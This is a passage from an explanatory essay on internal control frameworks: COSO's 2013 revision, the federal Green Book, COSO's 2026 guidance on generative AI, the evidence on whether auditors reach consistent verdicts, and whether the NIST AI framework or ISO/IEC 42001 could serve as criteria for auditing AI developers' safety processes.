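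The center's governing board included the heads of the largest audit firms, and its chairman led PricewaterhouseCoopers, which was drafting the revision for COSO. The letter may not have expressed their personal views, but the group was well placed to know what auditors found hard to apply.

In the earlier example of late reviews, an assessor using the draft would have needed to know whether signing 70% of the entries on time was within the range. The AICPA asked COSO to connect the range with reasonable assurance and the "acceptable level" of risk, and to give examples of all three, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA seeks some changes to COSO's updated framework proposal* (2012). All three terms refer to the same threshold, which the draft did not specify.

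The Center for Audit Quality raised several related problems:

- For objectives outside financial reporting, the draft sorted failures into "major" and "minor" non-conformities. The center thought two grades were too few, and that COSO's examples did not show how to relate a failure to the company's tolerance for risk.
- The draft expected a company to apply each principle "consistently across the organization". An assessor could take this to mean that every division must use the same method, which would contradict the freedom COSO gave management elsewhere.
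- Some passages seemed to treat an internal audit department as necessary, although many small organizations do not have one.
- While both editions were in use, a company might pass under one and fail under the other.

The complaints about uniform methods and internal audit show that adding detail can lead an assessor to mistake a description of what companies usually do for a requirement, and so test for the wrong thing.

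COSO later published sample assessments, which partly answered the request for examples, but it did not supply a threshold.

Tim Leech doubted that the revision would help at all. He told Treasury & Risk that thousands of control failures had occurred since 1992 at companies whose auditors had certified their systems as sound. Chuck Landes, who represented the AICPA on COSO's board, replied that the board had thought the 1992 framework needed freshening up but was not broken.

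### What changed in practice

Companies prepared for the new edition by matching their existing controls to the seventeen principles. In Protiviti's *Keeping Pace with SOX Compliance* (2014), 48% of respondents had not started. Another 29% had done the matching and needed only to refine their documents, 13% had found gaps to fix, and 2% had to rebuild their key controls. Almost three in ten of those who had started found a problem with the controls themselves.

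In FM magazine's *COSO transition getting a close look from auditors* (2014), Jennifer Burns of Deloitte described four kinds of gap. A company might fail to meet a principle, fail to meet a relevant point of focus, have a new control that it had not yet tested, or have a working control that it had not adequately documented. Her colleague Sandy Herrygers said many companies had added controls over outside service providers, such as controls over their codes of conduct. Companies also had to look more closely at whether the reports their managers relied on were accurate.

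Some of this work supports Leitch's forecast. Burns said some companies were making improvements to satisfy points of focus even though COSO did not require them to meet every one. Deloitte's auditors followed "one step behind" their clients, reviewing the matching as it progressed. But Herrygers said large, mature companies had seen less change because they already had many of the controls. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of audit checklists before and after 2013, so the evidence shows that some companies added controls and documents, but not how much longer audits became.

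Costs rose during the change. Nearly 75% of organizations in Protiviti's 2015 survey said their audit firm was paying more attention to financial controls, and audit fees rose for 58%, according to Global Compliance News' *After 13 years SOX compliance costs are still rising* (2015). The following year, Protiviti reported that 55% of respondents from public companies had spent more hours on compliance in 2015. Costs had fallen at some companies by Protiviti's *Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance Survey* (2017), probably because they had finished the change. Protiviti sells help with this work, but one would expect this pattern from a large one-time project.

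An extra test in 2015 could have come from the new edition of the framework or from audit firms' response to PCAOB inspections. In a speech that year, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel described a "perfect storm" in which companies were adopting the new edition just as audit firms were responding to problems that inspectors had found in their control audits.

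Regulators did not strictly enforce COSO's deadline for adopting the 2013 edition, which let researchers try to isolate the framework's effect by comparing companies that met the deadline with those that did not. According to Audit Analytics' *Adopting the 2013 COSO Framework*, 82% of companies with audited controls used the new edition for fiscal 2014 and 96% for fiscal 2015. Audit Analytics found that by 2017 only two such companies still named the old edition, but just 70% of companies where only management assessed the controls had changed.

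Companies that adopted the 2013 framework late already differed from those that adopted it on time. In *Determinants and consequences of noncompliance with the 2013 COSO framework*, Park, Qin, Seidel and Zhou studied 2,066 companies with audited controls and found that the 305 late ones were smaller, more often in financial distress and more likely to have a material weakness. Tadesse, Rosa and Parker (2022) likewise found in *The Adoption and Consequences of COSO 2013* that companies with control problems, especially in information technology, tended to be late. In the Park study, clients of the audit firm KPMG were also more likely to be late, apparently because KPMG had advised them not to rush.

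Park and co-authors therefore compared how the two groups changed over time. After the deadline, late companies received more comments from the SEC on their filings, and investors gave less weight to their unexpected earnings. The companies that changed on time became somewhat more cautious in their accounting, recording losses more quickly than gains. This is some evidence that the new edition affected reporting, but it could also reflect better management, since managers who update their control framework promptly may also be improving other things.

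The results for material weaknesses are harder to interpret. Udeh (2020), in *Observed effectiveness of the COSO 2013 framework*, found that companies that adopted the 2013 edition on time had fewer auditor-reported weaknesses than late adopters. The on-time companies also had fewer before the change, so the gap is weak evidence of the new edition's effect. Their number of reported weaknesses rose marginally afterward. The seventeen principles may have exposed weaknesses that companies had missed under the old text, or auditors may have looked harder because of the inspections.

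The accounting professionals surveyed in *A survey on firms' implementation of COSO's 2013 Internal Control–Integrated Framework* (Lawson, Muriel and Sanders, 2017) considered the seventeen principles an overall improvement, which fits the other evidence that the list helped companies find missing controls. Neither the survey nor the filings show whether assessors became better at judging how serious a gap was.

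### The Green Book: requiring documents

Federal agencies use a version of COSO's framework that relies more on written records. A 1982 law requires the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit arm, to issue control standards for the executive branch. The current edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), is usually called the Green Book and took effect with fiscal year 2026. It adapts COSO's five components and seventeen principles to government. Its principle on fraud, for example, also covers information security and improper payments, such as a benefit paid to someone who does not qualify.

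GAO's 2013 draft made both principles and attributes requirements, and an agency that considered an attribute irrelevant would have had to explain why in writing. The current edition treats attributes as guidance, much as COSO treats points of focus, except where an attribute requires a document. Those documents are the minimum records that every agency must have.

There are seven of these minimum requirements, plus a general duty to document the control system. One applies only if an agency decides that a principle is irrelevant. The table groups the other six.

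| Required record | What an assessor can check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Results of risk assessments | Whether the agency considered fraud, improper payments, information security and significant changes, and recorded its responses | Whether it missed an important risk or responded too weakly |
| A process for assessing significant changes | Whether the process existed before a new program began | Whether the agency recognized the changes that mattered |
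| Policies and procedures for control activities | Whether they state what the agency expects and what staff must do | Whether those actions reduce the risk enough |
| Results of monitoring | Whether someone evaluated and recorded them | Whether the monitoring was thorough |
| Control problems and corrective actions | Whether the agency evaluated each problem and completed the correction | Whether it acted soon enough and fixed the cause |

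The records of risk assessments and the process for assessing changes are new in the 2025 edition. If an agency launched an emergency grant program in three weeks, for example, an assessor could use the written risk assessment to check whether managers had considered applications from fictitious businesses and how they planned to handle them, rather than relying on the managers' memories.

An agency could produce a document that lists fraud as a risk and rates it "medium" but leads to no useful control. A missing document also does not automatically make a principle ineffective. Management considers the effect of the gap when deciding whether the principle is effective, and GAO asks management to use judgment and "reasonable care".

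GAO's Green Book goes further than COSO on how much control is enough. COSO treats risk tolerance as a precondition of internal control, while the Green Book's Principle 6 requires management to define it. For example, an agency might decide that no more than 2% of its grant money may go to ineligible applicants. If the actual figure is 5%, an assessor has a specific reason to question the controls. However, the agency chooses its own tolerance, and the same 5% would have been within the limit if it had chosen 6%.

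### Generative AI: adding metrics

In February 2026 COSO tried a different kind of detail in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, which is for organizations that use software such as chatbots and AI agents in their own work. Its five authors, three of them academics, apply the seventeen principles to this software and divide its uses into eight types, from extracting data to forecasting. For each type they list risks, controls under all five components, documents to keep, and metrics.

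The table gives four of the types. The last column shows what a company would have to add before an assessor could use each metric as a pass mark.

| Use of the software | One of COSO's suggested controls | One of its metrics | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | A person reviews fields that the software reads with low confidence | Accuracy for each type of document | How accurate is accurate enough |
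| Posting and reconciling transactions | Several people approve any change to the settings | Share of entries that staff reverse or override | What share signals a failing control |
| Forecasting | Staff compare forecasts with actual results | Average percentage error | How large an error is tolerable |
| Summarizing information | A person reviews summaries meant for strategic decisions or outside readers | Share of summaries that need correction | Which mistakes count |

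In the summary of its guidance on generative AI, COSO calls the controls "minimum control expectations", but in the detailed appendix it describes the examples as "illustrative, not exhaustive". An assessor who found one of the examples missing could not be sure that the company had failed to meet a requirement. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) recommends using the guidance to build on the 2013 framework, "not as a prescriptive rulebook".

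The clearest tests concern records. COSO defines "reliance" on AI as depending on its output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. For example, a company relies on software that matches journal entries to supporting documents if a manager approves the postings from the software's output alone, but not if an employee repeats the matching for a sample of entries and documents the result. A company that relies on the software should record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and keep enough evidence to support the control. An assessor can check most of this directly, but how much evidence is enough remains open, and Deloitte advises managers to agree on that with their auditors early.

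An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on one type of document. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team's software found termination clauses accurately in clean files but did much worse on scanned faxes. If the software were right on 99% of 900 clean files and 60% of 100 faxes, its overall accuracy would be 95.1%. It would meet a 95% target despite getting 40 faxes wrong. COSO suggests measuring each type of document separately, which would reveal the problem.

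A low override rate may mean that the software is usually right or that reviewers have stopped checking it. COSO lists such overreliance as a risk, so an assessor would need to repeat some of the reviews before relying on the rate.

COSO adds that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change, because this software does not always give the same answer to the same question. It expects organizations to set tolerances for several things at once, such as accuracy, bias and data leaks. These tolerances would answer Leitch's old question about what level of compliance a company expects, provided the company sets them before it sees the results.

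For financial reporting, an assessor can compare such a tolerance with materiality. Suppose a company lets its software post $400 million of invoices a year and tolerates errors in 2% of that amount. If the errors all ran in the same direction, they could misstate the accounts by $8 million. If a $5 million misstatement would matter to investors, the tolerance is too loose unless another control would catch the errors. But if the company also tolerates wrong answers 2% of the time from a customer service chatbot, accounting rules provide no comparable figure for judging that tolerance.

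## Do different assessors reach the same verdict?

Leech doubted that several teams given the same facts would reach reasonably consistent conclusions under COSO's framework. Its defenders expect trained people to agree well enough, at least when they also apply the surrounding rules. This is an empirical question, but nobody seems to have published a direct test. The available evidence is indirect and comes from opinion surveys, experiments on auditors, records of real audits and regulators' inspections. Most of it is more informative about auditors and their incentives than about the framework.

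### Agreement by chance

Most companies' controls pass, so two auditors can agree about most companies even if their criteria are poor. Suppose two auditors separately assess the same 100 companies. Each judges controls effective at 90 of them, and the two give the same verdict on 86 of the 100.

| | Second auditor: effective | Second auditor: ineffective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor: effective | 83 | 7 | 90 |
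| First auditor: ineffective | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 86% sounds good. But if each auditor had picked 90 companies at random, they would on average have both passed 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would have given 82 matching verdicts. The auditors beat chance by 4 companies when they could have beaten it by 18. Kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is the ratio of those two numbers:

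kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weak agreement is clearest in the failing verdicts, which are the ones an investor most needs to trust. Both auditors failed only 3 of the 17 companies that at least one of them failed.

If each auditor had failed half of the companies instead, chance alone would have produced 50 matches, and the same 86% agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.72. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many companies failed. But when failures are very rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so a good study would publish the full table as well. The SEC requires "reasonably consistent" measurements but has never set a figure for percentage agreement or kappa.

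Agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts are right. If a dishonest finance chief misleads two auditors, they will reach the same wrong verdict.

### What users said in 2006

The best-known evidence on consistency is a survey Gupta conducted for the IMA in the first quarter of 2006. It went to more than 15,000 people on the membership lists of the IMA and the Institute of Internal Auditors and on other lists of corporate practitioners. More than 2,000 responded, and nearly 400 of the replies were usable. They came from finance chiefs, controllers, internal auditors and Section 404 specialists.

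Only 34% of respondents believed "to a large extent" that COSO's 1992 framework met one of the SEC's four tests, that it permit reasonably consistent measurement of financial controls. Only 19% believed to a large extent that managers or auditors could use it to reach a high degree of consensus on whether controls were effective. Fewer than 10% of the managers thought it gave adequate guidance for the verdict that Section 404 requires.

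The respondents also relied on the framework less than their companies' reports implied. About 62% said that the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, rather than the framework, had largely guided their assessments. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, only 14% of managers and 7.5% of internal auditors had used the framework to a large extent, and 8.4% of respondents said their external auditors had. Gupta concluded in a later journal article on the same survey, *Management's evaluation of internal controls under Section 404(a)*, that this "nonreliance" should concern audit committees and regulators.

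The response rate is a serious problem because usable replies came from about 2.5% of recipients, and those who had struggled with Section 404 had more reason to answer. If 41% of recipients believed the framework could produce a high degree of consensus, but the doubters were three times as likely to reply, the survey would have reported 19%. Nobody knows whether the bias was that large, or whether there was any. The IMA called the respondents "representative" in its letter to the SEC without showing that they were.

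The IMA also had an interest in the result because it was promoting its own framework. Publishing the percentages for "to a large extent" made the results look worse for COSO. The 34% excludes any respondents who thought the framework permitted consistent measurement to a moderate extent, though that answer is arguably compatible with the SEC's word "reasonably".

The survey also collected only opinions, and respondents who had mostly followed the auditing standard had little basis for judging how consistently people could apply COSO's text. The survey is better evidence that the framework did not guide many assessments than that it led assessors to different verdicts.

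Two smaller surveys from the same year suggest where companies and auditors disagreed. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2006) asked 1,365 organizations about their second year under Section 404 and received 131 replies. It told the SEC that the most "tenuous" part of the process was probably judging how likely a failed test was to lead to a misstatement. Communication between management and external auditors was also most strained at this point. The Controllers' Leadership Roundtable, a membership group for corporate controllers, heard from only 14 members, all of whom used COSO's framework. One, at an energy company, complained that the audit firms "now make their own materiality rules" for evaluating deficiencies.

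Both surveys are too small to establish much. But the disputes in both are about how likely or how large an error must be, which COSO left open and the SEC, the PCAOB and the accounting rules address. This partly supports both sides. COSO's text did not settle these disputes, as Leech would have expected, but the surrounding rules had not settled them either.

### Experiments on auditors

Research on whether auditors agree about controls long predates COSO. In the best-known early study, *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton, 1974), 63 auditors each read 32 short descriptions of a payroll system and rated the strength of the controls on a six-point scale. The descriptions differed in six features, such as whether the company separated the duties of payroll staff. The correlation between two auditors' ratings averaged about 0.70. When the auditors rated the cases again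 some weeks later, the correlation with their own earlier ratings averaged about 0.81.

The second figure is a useful benchmark because auditors who do not fully agree with their own earlier ratings cannot be expected to agree perfectly with a colleague, whatever criteria they use. Some disagreement between assessors therefore comes from ordinary human inconsistency rather than from COSO.

It is still hard to tell from a correlation of 0.70 how often two auditors would reach the same verdict, because correlation measures only whether their ratings rise and fall together. Suppose one auditor rates three companies 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter colleague rates them 4, 3 and 2. Their ratings correlate perfectly, but if a company needs a 4 to pass, the first auditor passes two companies and the second passes one. Section 404 requires a yes-or-no conclusion, so assessors need to agree on what counts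 as a pass as well as on which companies are better.

Ashton's study of auditors could not have tested COSO's framework, which appeared 18 years later. The task was also much easier than a control audit. All the auditors had the same six facts about one process, payroll, so they did not have to decide what evidence to gather or judge a board's independence or a chief executive's integrity. Auditors who agree about payroll may still disagree about the control environment, where COSO's wording is hardest to apply.

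Later researchers studied what makes auditors agree. *Evaluation of Internal Controls over Payroll* describes an experiment with 17 auditors whose experience varied more than that of participants in previous studies. The researchers expected the more experienced auditors to agree more with one another. All 17 came from one national accounting firm. Because colleagues share training manuals and habits, agreement among them is limited evidence that another firm would reach the same verdict, which an investor needs to know.

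Background seems to matter across professions too. *Internal and external auditors* (Haron, 1996) compared the two groups' judgments of a payroll system and found more agreement between them in Britain than in the United States. Haron thought this was likely because the British groups had more similar qualifications and backgrounds, but said the explanation needed further study. If it is right, a profession could make its verdicts more consistent by training people alike, without changing the criteria. That consistency would depend on the assessors' shared habits, so a newcomer with only the text might not reach the same conclusions.

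Some experiments since 2002 have examined what influences the people involved in these judgments. *A Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Implementation Evaluation of Internal Control Effectiveness Judgments* explores whether the order in which people receive information affects their conclusions about controls, and whether the effect depends on their occupation. Gooden-Sanderson (2014), in *The Internal Audit Function as an Auditor Persuasion Tactic*, studied whether auditors who rely on a company's internal audit staff find it easier to persuade managers that a material weakness exists. The first study mainly tests the assessor, while the second is closer to a test of incentives and negotiation because the auditor and manager already disagree when the persuasion begins.

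### Managers and auditors at the same company

In real audits, management and the auditor assess the same company against the same framework, so their verdicts can be compared. Bedard and Graham (2011) did this in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, using audit firms' records from the early years of Section 404. Auditors had detected about three-quarters of the uncorrected deficiencies, usually by testing controls. Managers tended to rate deficiencies as less severe than the auditors did.

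The difference in detection doesn't show that the two groups read the criteria differently. A manager who never tests a control cannot judge whether it failed. Managers may also have found and corrected other problems before year-end, so auditors would have found a larger share of those that remained.

The difference in grading is closer to what Leech had in mind, because two assessors were judging the same deficiency. But the grades, from an ordinary deficiency up to a material weakness, came from the auditing standard, not the 1992 framework, which had no such scale. Managers were also consistently more lenient than auditors, which suggests that incentives influenced the grading, since managers have to disclose a material weakness in their own company, while auditors risk blame for missing one. If vague criteria were the only problem, one would expect managers to be stricter than auditors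 about as often as they were more lenient.

Vague criteria may still have contributed. A manager who wants a lenient grade can defend it more easily when the standard is "reasonable possibility" than when it is a fixed number. The study therefore tests incentives and the grading rules together, and gives little information about COSO's components.

A company's management and its auditor may also agree and both be wrong. *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls*, a working paper by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, examines companies that later restated their accounts, many of which had not reported a material weakness beforehand. The researchers used the PCAOB's confidential data on control deficiencies and on faults that inspectors had found in the control audits. They found that a significant reason for the missing reports was that auditors had not identified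 the relevant controls to evaluate, which they thought others had overlooked as a cause.

This is mainly a finding about auditors. An auditor who never looks for the control that should prevent a company from recording sales too early has not yet considered how much control is enough. A defender of COSO could fairly say that no wording in the framework would have helped. A critic could answer that good criteria should direct an assessor to the right controls, but the SEC and PCAOB assigned most of that task to the auditing standard.

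### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms by reading parts of the files for selected audits. It publicly reports cases in which a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Audit Watchdog Faults Accounting Firms* (2013) reported that in nearly a quarter of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2011, the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on controls, a sharp increase from 2010.

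The latest figures are much better. On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB released its reports on 2025 inspections of the six largest firms, which mostly covered audits for financial years ending in 2024. The table is based on four of these reports: *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). The last three columns show how often the inspectors cited the control-audit standard, AS 2201, when describing serious deficiencies.

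| Firm | Audits reviewed in 2025 that covered controls | Of these, audits with a serious deficiency in the control work | Citations, 2023 | Citations, 2024 | Citations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 56 | 7 | 36 | 30 | 15 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 55 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Ernst & Young | 59 | 3 | 49 | 54 | 4 |
| Deloitte | 57 | 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 227 | 16 | 111 | 105 | 27 |

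About 7% of the control audits that inspectors reviewed at these "Big Four" firms had a serious deficiency. Including problems with the audit of the accounts, the Big Four's rate was 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at the other two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also fell but were still 34% and 33% (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

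At each Big Four firm, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because they seemed risky and 12 at random, while a team studying particular topics chose the other four. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of wrong verdicts. The PCAOB warns that the results do not represent all of a firm's audits and are not necessarily comparable between years. The random selections are a better guide to ordinary work. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) expected about 19% of randomly selected audits to have a serious deficiency, against 37% of those that inspectors chose for risk.

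A finding also concerns the auditor's evidence rather than the company, so an auditor who skips a test may still have given the correct opinion. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the opinion was correct, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public filings but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* stresses that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. The center represents auditors and so has a reason to emphasize this figure, which is also a poor measure of whether control opinions are correct.

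One KPMG client held assets for its customers that could be reached only with passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG did not identify or test any control over the loss or misuse of those devices. Another client, a lender, planned an independent review of its loan ratings but did not finish it for every lending unit, and KPMG did not evaluate the gap. Ernst & Young tested a company's review of its accrued sales incentives without checking how the reviewers had decided that the underlying budgets were reasonable.

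In the 16 cases, the inspectors nearly always fault the auditor under the PCAOB's standard, either for missing an important control or for accepting on too little evidence that a control worked. None of the cases depends on whether a COSO principle was present and functioning.

The staff's list of common failures in 2024 is more relevant to the dispute about criteria. Some audit teams did not properly evaluate whether the deficiencies they found amounted to a material weakness, alone or in combination. One team credited substitute controls that did not cover all the risks the failed control was meant to address. But the staff describe these as inadequate evaluations, so the cases do not show that two careful teams would have graded the same deficiency differently.

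Inspections sometimes lead auditors to change their verdict. In connection with the 2023 inspections, Ernst & Young changed its opinion on two companies' controls to adverse, and PricewaterhouseCoopers did so for one company. Those were 3 of the 101 control audits that inspectors reviewed at the two firms that year. The criteria had not changed between the two opinions, so new evidence or a more careful look probably explains the reversals better than COSO's wording. Three cases from a sample weighted toward risky audits cannot establish an error rate, and inspections would rarely uncover adverse opinions on companies that should have passed.

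### When the pressure changes and the criteria do not

Auditors' verdicts appear to depend on regulatory scrutiny as well as on the criteria. By 2009 auditors were issuing fewer adverse opinions on controls, and the SEC suspected that they were systematically missing material weaknesses. The PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether audit firms had enough evidence for their control opinions. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits*, DeFond and Lennox found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's control audits, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions, including to companies whose accounts were misstated.

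COSO's 1992 framework remained essentially unchanged until 2013, so its wording cannot explain why some firms became stricter than others. The study mainly tests incentives, and it suggests that a good part of the variation in verdicts comes from how hard auditors look and the consequences they face if they don't. It does not rule out the framework as a cause, however, because more precise criteria might have reduced the effect of enforcement.

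The inspectors' own verdicts may face similar pressures. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026) questioned the drop from 20% to 8%. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The post estimated a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation would produce such a large drop. It also noted that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and that the PCAOB had not published a study explaining the improvement, though it had done so the year before. The Big Four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggested that the board, or less probably the SEC, might have removed some of the staff's findings.

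It acknowledged that this was speculation about a confidential process. The calculation of the odds also has limited value because inspectors choose most audits for their risk, so a different selection could change the rate even if auditors did no better and inspectors were no more lenient. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Real improvement and softer inspection may both have contributed, but their effects cannot be separated using the published figures. Inspectors also use judgment in applying their standard, so inspection rates are an unreliable measure of other assessors' consistency.

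### The study that is missing

To isolate the framework's effect, researchers would have to hold the facts and incentives constant and change only the texts that the assessors use. They could prepare files on 20 companies, each containing the kinds of material an audit team would have: descriptions of controls, test results, board minutes, interview notes and draft accounts. Several teams, working separately, would then assess every file. The researchers would randomly assign the teams to groups and give each group different texts.

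| Group | Texts the teams may use |
|---|---|
| 1 | COSO's 2013 framework alone |
| 2 | COSO's framework with the SEC's guidance and definition of a material weakness, the PCAOB's standard and the accounting rules |
| 3 | The same surrounding rules without COSO's framework |

The comparison between the first two groups matters most. If teams with COSO alone often disagreed but teams with all the texts did not, Leech would be right about the framework, and its defenders would be right that the combined rules make up for it. If teams in the second group disagreed as often as those in the first, the combined rules would not be specific enough either. If teams within each group agreed, the complaint about consistency would be much weaker. The third group's results would show whether COSO's framework adds anything to the verdicts once assessors have the other rules.

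About half of the 20 companies should have a serious weakness. If only one in ten failed, as in the earlier example, there would be just two failures, and a single disagreement about either would have a large effect on kappa. An even split would make the results easier to interpret. Suppose, using invented figures, that pairs of teams using COSO alone agreed on 66% of the files, pairs using the full set of rules agreed on 84%, and each team failed half the companies. Kappa would be 0.32 for COSO alone and 0.68 for the full set of rules.

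Each team should also record its conclusion on every principle or deficiency it considered, not only its final verdict. Otherwise, two teams that failed a company for unrelated reasons would count as agreeing. The records might also show that assessors agree about invoice checks but disagree about integrity and board oversight, in which case COSO would know where its wording needs work.

The teams should come from several audit firms and include company managers as well as auditors. If two teams from the same firm agreed much more often than teams from different firms, the reason would probably be shared training or a house manual. At least in the first group, researchers would also need teams that had not spent years using the surrounding rules, since an experienced auditor cannot forget the definition of a material weakness. Accountants from countries without a Section 404 audit might be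 suitable.

Some of the files should describe real companies whose weaknesses later came to light, with identifying details removed. The researchers could then check whether the teams were right as well as whether they agreed. These companies should include some that never had to restate their accounts, because the weaknesses would be too easy to spot if the files came only from scandals.

The study would be expensive because a full control audit takes far longer than Ashton's payroll cases, and a shortened file might leave out details that difficult judgments depend on. A cheaper version could cover only the control environment and one process, such as revenue. To test the framework, either version would have to leave out fees, deadlines and client pressure. Real auditors might therefore agree less than the study's teams, or agree more because they had all learned what inspectors look for.

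## Could the NIST AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001 serve as criteria for AI safety audits?

Anyone who wants to audit an AI developer's safety processes must choose, as the SEC did in 2003, between writing new criteria and accepting an existing framework. COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI is for organizations that use the software, not the companies that build it. Two other documents are closer to suitable criteria. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages the AI systems it develops, provides or uses.

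### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote its framework under a 2020 law and released version 1.0 in January 2023. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the agency describes it as voluntary and flexible enough for organizations of any size in any sector. It has four functions:

- *Govern* concerns the whole organization, including its policies, its culture and who is responsible for AI risks.
- *Map* means working out where and how people will use a particular AI system, and what could go wrong.
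- *Measure* means analyzing and testing for those risks.
- *Manage* means deciding which risks matter most and acting on them.

According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an anonymous online guide, the framework's functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result the organization should achieve, as a COSO principle does. The first, GOVERN 1.1, is to understand, manage and document the legal requirements for AI, as Saxton (2026) paraphrases it in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*. The company has to choose controls that achieve this. NIST expects organizations to apply the framework "in varying degrees and capacities", so a company could use 20 of the 72 subcategories and still truthfully say it follows the framework.

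Version 1.0 of the NIST framework was still current in early December 2026, although NIST was revising it. In July 2025 the White House had told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has also added material for particular uses, and its project web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure. The generative AI profile covers twelve risks, one of which is that a system could give people information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

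New documents may look unfamiliar because federal agencies have changed their terms for AI. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to write "superintelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST used the new term that November when it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example to carry out a cyberattack.

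### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published their standard in December 2023. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). It sets out seven clauses of requirements, on the organization's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A company that follows them goes through roughly these steps:

1. It decides which activities and AI systems its management system will cover, and records this as the scope.
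2. Top managers adopt an AI policy and make named people or roles responsible for it.
3. The company writes its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses its risks, including possible harm to individuals and societies.
4. It chooses controls to reduce those risks and compares them with the 38 reference controls in the standard's Annex A. A "statement of applicability" lists the controls it needs, with reasons for including or excluding controls.
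5. It operates and monitors the controls, carries out internal audits and corrects any "nonconformity", which is a failure to meet a requirement.

The 38 controls fall into nine groups, ranging from AI policies and data quality to dealings with suppliers. A company does not have to use all of them and may design its own. The company should consider the guidance that Annex B gives on each control, but it does not have to explain in its statement of applicability why it ignored any of it.

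The choice of scope matters more than the choice of controls. Section 404 requires a company to assess all of its internal control over financial reporting. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could limit its management system to the chatbot it sells to businesses and leave out the team that is training its next model. It would first have to consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties, but it would make the decision itself. "Top management" would then mean the people who run the chatbot business, so the developer's chief executive might have no duties under the standard.

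ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. This definition avoids the circular wording of COSO's 1992 test, but it measures a company against its own plans. A developer that planned little testing would meet it by completing that testing and achieving the results it planned.

### The SEC's four tests

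The SEC took its four tests from a general attestation standard, so they also work for subjects other than financial controls. The table applies them to the question of whether an auditor could use the document to judge if a developer keeps severe risks from its most capable models acceptably low.

| Test | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Free from bias | Probably passes. NIST earns no audit fees and took public comments on two drafts. But a government can order changes for political reasons. | Probably passes as a text. The danger lies in its use, because the company chooses the scope and may exclude controls if it gives reasons. |
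| Reasonably consistent in measurement | Fails on its own. The subcategories describe good results without stating how much is enough. | Passes for whether a policy, plan or record exists. Fails for whether a model is safe enough, because each company sets its own criteria. |
| Sufficiently complete | Doubtful. It covers many kinds of risk, but an organization may apply only part of it. | Doubtful. The company must add any controls its risks call for, but the scope can leave out its riskiest models. |
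| Relevant | Passes. It concerns the management of AI risks. | Passes if the scope includes the models in question. |

The consistency test is the hardest for both documents to meet. Unlike COSO's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to design its risk assessments so that repeating them can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". But this rule applies only within one company. Two developers could each use a repeatable method and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one tolerates more risk.

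COSO's framework has the same gap, but accounting rules and the SEC's definition of a material weakness fill much of it. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have no similar outside rules to define a severe AI risk and set how likely one can be before a developer fails the audit.

### Evidence and failure for two requirements

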